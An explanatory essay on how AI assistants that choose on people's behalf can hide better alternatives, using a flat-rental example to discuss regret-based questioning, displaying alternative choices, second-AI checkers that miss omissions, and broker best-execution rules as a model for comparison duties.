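| A | 5.8 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 2.4 |
| B | 8.2 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| D | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.2 |

An assistant that follows the rule rents D, although D isn't the best flat at any of these weights. D comes closest at 0.5, where A and B are both still one point better. If every weight in the range is equally likely, renting D loses 1.6 points on average, while renting either A or B loses 0.6. The tenant in the example, whose true weight is 0.3, would lose more in D (1.8 points) than in A, and they still wouldn't complain. Caution therefore creates its own opportunity cost. Tossing a coin between A and B would keep the expected loss to at most 1.2 points whatever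 the weight, though the tenant could still lose 2.4 points on an unlucky toss.

Minimax regret is more useful for deciding what to ask. Craig Boutilier and colleagues developed a method based on it in the 2000s, which *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) summarises as a loop. The system works out the smallest worst-case loss it can guarantee, asks a question, discards the preferences the answer rules out, and recalculates. Some questions help much more than others.

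| Question | Weights left after the less helpful answer | Flat with the smallest worst-case loss | That loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 to 0.8 | D | 2.2 |
| "Do you care about your commute?" | 0.2 to 0.8 | D | 2.2 |
| "Would you give up 1 point of quiet for 2 points of commute?" | 0.33 to 0.8 | A | 1.3 |
| "Which matters more to you, commute or quiet?" | 0.5 to 0.8 | A | 0 |

The last question works best because the better option switches between A and B at a weight of exactly 0.5. This tenant would say that quiet matters more, which narrows the weight to between 0.2 and 0.5 and reduces B's worst-case loss to zero. The assistant can then rent B without knowing the exact weight.

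This also means the assistant may learn very little about the tenant. Suppose another flat, F, scores 8 on both features. It is worth 8 at any weight, so its worst-case loss is only 0.2 points and the assistant has little reason to ask the tenant anything. If somebody else rents F the next morning, the assistant has to choose between A and B again and knows no more about the tenant than before.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) raises this problem in a setting where the options keep changing. The paper aims to learn what each stakeholder wants from a transplant policy, and notes that a limit on regret for one set of policies doesn't generally carry over to another. Estimates of people's preference weights do carry over. A system can obtain them by minimising regret over every possible direction of preference, but the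 regret must be very low. With the weight vector scaled to length 1, estimating it to within ε requires a worst-case regret of ε²/2, so an accuracy of 0.1 requires a regret of 0.005. An assistant that will choose for someone for years therefore has reason to ask more questions than one that is renting a single flat.

Finding the best questions can also take too much computation. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) proves that the problem is generally NP-hard when the options form a discrete list, so no known method stays fast as the list grows. The problem is easy with four flats and two features, but a large city and twenty features would require shortcuts.

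A more basic limit is that the calculation covers only the options and weights the assistant considers. If the assistant never found B, it would put A's worst-case loss at 0.2 points, because D is slightly better at a weight of 0.2. If it found B but assumed the weight on commute was between 0.65 and 0.75, it would put A's worst-case loss at zero. Either way, the calculation would give it almost no reason to ask, even though the tenant was losing 1.6 points.

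### Showing the paths not taken

The tenant may also find it easier to choose between two flats than to answer a question about weights. In the ReSHAPE tests, agents that showed plans to the simulated user did better than agents that asked questions.

In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) propose that an AI agent should finish its task without interrupting the user and then show which other choices it could have made. They imagine a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and 6 adults. The agent assumes the children live in the state and returns a price that matches the aquarium's website. The teacher checks the price, buys the tickets and has to pay a surcharge on arrival. Showing both the resident and non-resident prices would have exposed the assumption before the teacher paid.

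They tested the idea on 48 people who knew some statistics but weren't experts. Each participant considered whether having children affects how often people have affairs, and whether size affects which capuchin monkeys win fights. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses of the same data, with results ranging from negative to positive. Participants saw only the analysis with the highest or lowest result for one question. For the other, they saw either three analyses (the lowest, middle and highest) or all nine. They stated their beliefs before and after seeing the analyses.

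The main measure was how far people moved towards an extreme result. Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has given that result a weight of 0.6. When people saw several analyses, the researchers calculated the weight using the result each person had moved towards.

| Measure | Change when people saw several analyses instead of one | Effect size | Probability that the change is in the predicted direction |
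|---|---|---|---|
| Weight given to an extreme result | 0.28 lower | −0.63 | 99.9% |
| Distance of final belief from the middle result | 0.95 standardised units closer | −0.38 | 96.5% |
| Range of answers people thought plausible | Slightly wider | 0.09 | 73.9% |
| Time spent on the results | 138 seconds longer | 0.96 | Almost 100% |
| Mental load from the complexity of the task, from 1 to 9 | 0.67 points higher | 0.40 | 99.4% |
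| Mental load from the way the results were presented, from 1 to 9 | 0.41 points higher | 0.31 | 95.2% |
| Productive mental effort, from 1 to 9 | 0.18 points higher | 0.17 | 82.4% |

When people could clearly see alternatives, they relied less on one extreme answer, but they spent over two minutes longer and put in some extra effort. About two thirds still preferred the display with several analyses.

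Nine analyses reduced reliance on extreme results slightly more than three did (an effect of −0.20), but they also raised the load from the task's complexity (0.22) and lowered productive effort (−0.14). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that a small sample is a promising middle ground. That may be right, but only 24 people saw each version, and all these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

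The participants rarely thought of alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six named a specific change to the analysis. Ten others wanted to try different variables or models but didn't say which. One of them said they might try another approach but were "not sure what exactly those would entail". The tenant in A likewise may suspect that better flats exist but can't name one to ask about.

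The experiment probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use, because an agent's single answer won't always be the most extreme one. The researchers also excluded some outliers from the main measure, which they hadn't planned to do. More importantly, they counted people moving towards the middle as a success, which makes sense for a question of fact but not for a choice of home. One participant settled on the analysis that best matched what they already believed. That is a bad way to answer a factual question about monkeys, but a tenant who picks the flat that best matches what they already care about is using the display as intended.

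The benefit of showing alternatives also depends on which ones the assistant picks. If it shows A next to C and D, the tenant will choose A more confidently and still not hear of B. In the earlier model of a thousand options, the person lost 1.30 on average. If the AI showed its top three and the person always recognised the best of them, the average loss would fall to about 0.8, and with its top nine, to about 0.4.

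An assistant that suspects it has the weights wrong could do better with a shorter list, showing the best flat for someone who cares more about the commute and the best for someone who cares more about quiet. In the example, the tenant would need to see only A and B.

### Keeping the alternatives open

People have to make some choices before they know what they want. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) discusses decisions that change the person who makes them and are hard to reverse, such as choosing a career. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called making such a decision knowingly "opting", as opposed to drifting into it. Ji argues that an AI can make people seem to opt while they actually drift, because it has already determined which futures look realistic or worth having. In one of his examples, a student picks computer science because AI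 has made it look valuable, while the same technology is reducing the number of entry-level jobs.

Ji thinks opportunity costs can stay invisible even when people have plenty of options, which is a fair objection to any display the AI itself puts together. His remedies include keeping alternatives visible until the person commits irreversibly. He also wants institutions to keep lasting records of the assumptions and values behind a recommendation, and to help people return to a path that an AI steered them away from, which he calls "counterfactual reparation".

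The argument is philosophical and Ji doesn't test it on anyone, but the flat example shows what a record could add. If the assistant had recorded that it gave the commute a weight of 0.7 and passed over B, the tenant could read this a year later and see that the assistant had misjudged their priorities. B might be gone by then, but they could correct the weights before the next move. If the record left out B, the tenant would learn only that the weights were wrong. Because a record reveals nothing unless someone reads it, records seem most useful to someone who already has doubts, or to an auditor who reads many of them.

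### Asking a second AI

A second AI could read the files so that the person doesn't have to. It would receive the tenant's request and the first assistant's choice, and look for a better option. To do this, it would have to notice what is missing, which language models have been surprisingly bad at.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, and asked which lines were gone. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The best model had an average F1 score of 71.2 out of 100, and most scored below 50. When the researchers added lines instead of removing them, three of these models scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models miss gaps because their attention mechanism, which relates pieces of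 text to each other, has no text to attend to there. Putting a marker in each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average, which fits that explanation.

Those models are old now, and reading two versions of a poem is simpler than reviewing a decision. Two papers from August 2026 tested newer models on tasks closer to the second AI's job.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that write answer keys, or lists of every acceptable answer to a question. In one task, a model was given 15 words and had to list those that met a condition, such as containing a double letter. Models were much better at judging the words one at a time than at listing all that qualified, and their lists mostly went wrong by leaving words out. Models that reviewed such keys detected wrongly added answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. In one version of the test, the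 reviewer's detection rate for missing answers was not clearly above zero after allowing for false alarms on correct keys.

Reasoning and writing a program each closed much of the gap between listing the words that meet a condition and judging them. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 out of 1 when listing words and 0.93 when judging them. With reasoning switched on, its listing score rose to 0.98. Even a very small model that scored 0.26 on listing scored 0.999 when it wrote the condition as a short program for the computer to apply. An assistant searching a thousand flat listings should therefore write down how it scores a flat and have a program score every listing, rather than read through them and name the good ones.

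That would prevent search loss among the listings the program can read, but a program with reversed weights will still rank A above B. Reasoning also helped less where no simple rule defined the right answers. In writing tests for computer code, reasoning reduced the gap for Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.27 to 0.10 but did not help GPT-5.1.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI judges on notes that AI systems write for doctors after a consultation. Each judge read the transcript and scored two versions of a note, one of which contained an error. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the judge's design. When the error was an omission, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Rewording the prompt, optimizing it automatically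 and taking several votes didn't make the judges usable for finding omissions.

Replacing the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of specific ones did help. The AI first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each was in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of good ones. A cheaper version, which did everything in a single prompt, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both usually missed the omission when the note mentioned the missing fact under another heading.

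The same change would help the tenant. A second AI might say that flat A looks excellent if it is only asked whether anything is better. It would do better to list everything the tenant has said about homes and check A against each item. If the tenant once mentioned that noise keeps them awake, the check would show that A scores only 5 for quiet. The second AI could also compare A with every other flat in the tenant's price range, so that B would at least be considered.

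A checker that catches a third of omissions could still be worthwhile. Suppose an assistant misses a clearly better option in 100 of 1,000 decisions, and the second AI performs as well as the single prompt did on medical notes. It would find about 37 of the 100 and raise about 56 false alarms on the other 900. Those false alarms would be a nuisance if each required a long investigation, but the tenant only has to look at the suggested flat and decide whether they like it more. For important decisions, a human checker might be better. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught omissions in medical notes at roughly the same rate as other errors.

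### Two AIs with the same mistake

A second AI can find B and still agree with the first that A is better, because both would read the same complaint about the slow train and might draw the same conclusion.

Suppose each AI misreads 30 of every 100 tenants. If their mistakes are independent, both would misread about 9 of the same tenants, so the second AI would disagree with the first on the other 21 that the first misreads. A second AI that is a copy of the first and always reaches the same conclusion would catch none of these mistakes. Models from different companies probably fall somewhere in between, since they learn from much of the same text.

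If the two AIs' mistakes were independent, the second would also disagree in 21 cases where the first was right. When they disagree, it is therefore better to ask the tenant than to overrule the first AI.

The second AI would be more useful if its developer had it play the adversary from minimax regret instead of guessing the tenant's weights. The adversary looks for the plausible weights and the available flat that make A look worst. Here it would return B and a weight of 0.2 on commute, at which A loses by 2.4 points. The first assistant could then ask the tenant whether quiet might matter that much to them. The two AIs can share the same opinions because their jobs differ, but somebody still has to decide which weights count as plausible.

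Debate is a similar method, in which one AI argues for A, another argues for the best alternative it can find, and a judge decides. The AI arguing against A has an incentive to mention the noise, so a tenant who acts as judge would hear about B and could decide how much each factor matters. If a third AI judges instead and believes that the commute matters most, A wins. Debate worked better than the other oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied, but their judge was given both answers. The judge in a debate about flats can consider B only if one of the debaters has found it.

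### Running the same decision twice

A developer could find out how much its customers are losing by repeating a sample of decisions with a different model, a different set of websites or different weights, and comparing the results. The methods above don't measure this loss. Anthropic used this kind of comparison to find that people with weaker agents were getting worse prices.

Research on stockbrokers shows how much a comparison like this can reveal. A small investor who sends an order to one broker can't see what price another would have got them at the same moment. For *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades* (2025), Schwarz, Barber and colleagues placed 85,000 orders through six accounts at five brokers, sending identical orders simultaneously. The average cost of buying and then selling, excluding commission, ranged from 0.07% in the cheapest account to 0.46% in the most expensive.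 An article on the research from Washington University in St. Louis's business school, *Study finds ‘astonishing’ differences in brokers’ pricing of stock trades* (WashU Olin, 2022), puts the average small investor's trade at $8,000, which would cost $5.60 in the cheapest account and $36.80 in the most expensive.

The differences arose because wholesalers, the firms that fill most of these orders, systematically gave different brokers different prices for the same trade. According to the article, the range of prices surprised even the researchers. An investor with only one account could not have seen it.

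A developer could do something similar with flats before giving all 1,000 tenants in the earlier example a flat like A. If it picked 200 of them at random and let each compare A with B, about 100 would choose B, because half the tenants care more about quiet. The developer could then be fairly confident that between 43% and 57% of all the tenants preferred B, and that its assistant was misjudging what roughly half of them wanted.

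The other 800 tenants benefit only once the developer uses the result to change the assistant. The comparison also works only if people can judge the options, though two flats that differ in noise and distance from work should be easier to compare than the bundles of deals in Anthropic's experiment.

### A duty to compare

FINRA, the body that oversees brokers in the United States, has required "best execution" in some form since 1968. Under FINRA's *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning*, a broker must use "reasonable diligence" to find the best market for an order, so that the customer's price is as favourable as possible under the conditions at the time. The number of markets the broker checked is one factor in judging that diligence.

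A broker that doesn't review every order separately must compare its results with what competing markets offer, for each security and type of order, at least every quarter. If it finds material differences, it must change where it sends orders or justify not doing so. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-15* (2026) restates that the broker can't limit the review to the markets it already uses. The review is required even if no customer complains or knows that a better price existed.

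A similar rule for letting assistants would mainly reduce search loss. A company whose assistant checked only one site would have to find out regularly what the others offered, then add them or explain why not. Selection loss would be harder to reduce. Almost every investor would rather pay less, so a regulator can compare two prices without knowing anything about the customer. Comparing flats depends on the tenant's priorities, and a review that used the assistant's own weights would confirm every quarter that A was the best choice. FINRA's rule lists "customer needs and expectations" among the factors to consider, but a rule for flats would have to centre on them, perhaps by requiring the assistant to ask about any priority that would change the result.

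The broker's duty also has a gap that resembles the ReSHAPE travellers' situation. If a customer sends an unsolicited instruction to use a particular market, the broker must carry it out but doesn't have to look for a better market. A tenant who asks for a commute score of at least 6 has similarly ruled out B. If a letting rule had the same exception, the assistant could follow the tenant's request without ever mentioning what that request excluded.

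The duty hasn't ensured that customers get the best price, even where prices are easy to compare. Huang, Jorion and colleagues (2024), in *Who Is Minding the Store*, used 150,000 trades to study where brokers send their customers' orders. Some wholesalers were persistently more expensive than others for the same broker, yet most brokers hardly changed their routing. In a simulation, sending orders to the wholesalers that had performed best in the past reduced trading costs by 34%.

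Huang and colleagues told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that one remedy would be to demand better reasons from brokers that don't change their routing. They added that they couldn't say whether more active routing would make prices worse overall. Wholesalers might set their prices differently if every broker shopped around, and a simulation based on past prices can't capture that.

The SEC has proposed dropping a rule that generally stops markets from filling orders at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere. This would leave investors more dependent on brokers' duty of best execution. FINRA has asked for comments on how to update its guidance, including whether brokers use AI to decide where to send orders and whether it should issue guidance on that use. Brokers that use AI could then have to compare options for their customers, a duty that does not apply when an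 AI rents a flat for someone.

### Which decisions deserve a second look

People can't review every alternative to each choice an assistant makes for them. In the Agentic Path Maps study, seeing several analyses took an extra 138 seconds. At that rate, reviewing 100 small decisions a day would take almost four hours, and the person might as well make the decisions themselves. Most comparisons would be quicker to read than a statistical analysis, but people would probably stop looking at them long before they had seen all 100.

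An assistant that is sure about the commute would leave flat A off its list of alternatives, for the same reason that it saw no need to ask about noise. The obvious solution, showing alternatives only when a lot is at stake, would therefore not reveal flat A.

Choosing at random which decisions to show alternatives for avoids this. If the assistant showed them for one decision in 50, someone with 100 decisions a day would see about two comparisons and spend less than five minutes on them. A mistake that recurs every day, such as ordering lunch from the worse café, would have a 64% chance of coming up within 50 days. A decision made once in five years, such as which flat to rent, would almost certainly not come up.

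Large and rare decisions need a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the assistant's confidence. For example, the assistant could always show at least one quite different alternative before committing the person to anything that costs more than a month's pay or lasts longer than a year. Renting a flat would normally meet both conditions, so the assistant would show an alternative even if it was sure the tenant wanted to live near the station.
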